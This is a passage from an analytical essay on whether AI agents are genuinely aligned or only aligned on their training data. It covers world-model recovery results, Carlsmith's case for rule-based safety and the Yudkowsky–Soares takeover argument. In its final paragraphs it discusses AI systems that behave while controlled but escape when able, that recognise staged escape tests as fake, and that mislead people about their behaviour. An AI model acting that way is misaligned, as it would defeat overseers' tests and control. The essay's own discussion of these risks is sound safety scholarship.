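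Later work extends the result to agents that act over many steps and affect their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal someone gives it, up to n stages long, and does nearly as well as the best possible agent. They ask it to choose between two bets, such as whether a certain action will lead to a certain result at most 40 times in the next 100 attempts or more often than that. From the point where it switches from one bet to the other, they can estimate the probability P of the result, with an error of at most

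√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 stages, and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 stages. An agent that only has to plan one step ahead may have no such model.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as part of a three-way relationship between an agent's behaviour, its goal and a model of the world. A planner uses a goal and a model of the world to work out what to do. Other methods use an agent's behaviour and a model of the world to infer its goal. Their own method uses the agent's behaviour and its goal to recover its model of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything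 around them. The extended result requires competence at fewer goals, but recovering the model still requires knowing the agent's goal in advance.

### Finite tests and vague boundaries

A defender of the degree view can object that nobody tests an agent under every change. Experimenters can move the coin a thousand times, change the colours and add enemies, but they have still tested only a finite set of examples. An agent that passes has behaved in line with the intended goal in more situations, but it may fail in the next one.

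That is right about the evidence, but the question was whether there is a difference to find. The CoinRun agent was disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one.

The other objection is that no line separates the two kinds of alignment. The mice in the maze experiments found the cheese in some positions and not in others, and the Monster Gridworld agent preferred shields more than it should have but less than it might have. It would be arbitrary to say that alignment becomes genuine at 90 positions out of 122.

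Any exact cutoff would be arbitrary, but plenty of real differences have vague boundaries. Nobody can say at which minute day becomes night, yet noon is still different from midnight. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. People might wonder whether something with two or six tines is a fork, and a network may well get it wrong, but this doesn't cast doubt on ordinary forks with four.

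The same post argues that dividing cases into those inside and outside the training distribution is too crude. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably manage one with four, because its training included similar cases on both sides. A fork with two tines is outside that range, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is further outside still. How far a new case is from the training examples, and in what direction, therefore matters, and a single number for coverage leaves this out.

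The vagueness does mean that being "genuinely aligned" is a matter of degree. An agent's behaviour can depend on the right thing strongly or weakly, and in most circumstances or only a few. But this dependence differs from coverage in training. The original CoinRun agent had full coverage, yet its behaviour hardly depended on the coin.

### How much agreement a task needs

People rarely need a system to agree with them in every conceivable case. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that how much agreement people need depends on what the system has to do. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will have strange drives that happened to produce high scores in training, and that a superintelligent system with such drives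 would take over the world and turn it into something worthless to people.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will have strange motivations, and he accepts that this would be disastrous in a system with complete power over the future. In a talk on the same subject, he says he wouldn't feel great about giving a human that power either. But he thinks developers should be pursuing the less demanding goal of building systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system has to behave well, or at least fail without causing a catastrophe, in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but it can behave oddly in situations that never arise.

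He compares this to recognizing cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, so they evidently don't recognize cats the way we do, but they can still be reliable enough to use on new photographs. Producing the most catlike image possible is harder because it tests the system's concept of a cat much more severely.

Suppose a system judges 9,999 out of 10,000 plans correctly. If its job is to approve or reject a plan that somebody gives it, it will be wrong about once in 10,000 times. If it searches a million plans for the one it rates highest, it will misjudge about 100 of them, and if it rates even one of those above all the good plans, it will choose that one. The system judges 99.99% of plans correctly in both cases, but a search for the highest rating tends to select plans it has misjudged.

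Carlsmith therefore wants safety to rest on rules about actions, such as not lying, rather than on a system's vision of the best future. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. If an honest system would refuse to deceive its way to power, a schmonest one may well refuse too. People's ideas of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, but if Sally would be honest in some unusual situation, we needn't expect Bob to lie there just because his concept differs slightly from hers.

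This works best if the system isn't looking for a way round the rule. A system told to make as much money as possible without lying may search for profitable ways to mislead people that honesty forbids but its own standard, schmonesty, allows. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for his approach.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a supplement to their book. They argue that a superintelligent system would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it would have so many new options. They compare this to a modern supermarket, where almost everything would have been an extreme option for our ancestors.

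An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows on a small scale how an agent's own ability can take it outside familiar conditions. Their agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its rewards. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning couldn't help.

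Carlsmith agrees that a superintelligent system might constantly face radically new situations but doesn't think this is inevitable. Developers could increase a system's abilities only where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking its work and training it on the tasks it actually does, so that they never become very different from its training. This seems sensible, but it requires developers to move slowly and to be able to judge work that may be beyond their own abilities.

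A reader of his essay objects that it is a mistake to think about very intelligent systems in terms of how well their behaviour generalizes. A system whose only goal is reward will work well while people can control it, and nobody should be surprised if it stops once it can escape. This is an ordinary rival like the wall-seeker, but testing for it is much more dangerous. An experimenter can move a coin at no risk, whereas finding out what this system does with a real chance to escape would require giving it one. Developers can stage a false opportunity instead, but a capable system may recognise that it is fake.

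Carlsmith acknowledges that his comparison with image classifiers doesn't cover AI systems that try to mislead people about how they will behave in new situations, since classifiers don't do this. He says he is very worried about such systems, and he treats ruling them out as a separate task that developers have to complete before they can learn much about behaviour in dangerous situations from good behaviour in safe ones.
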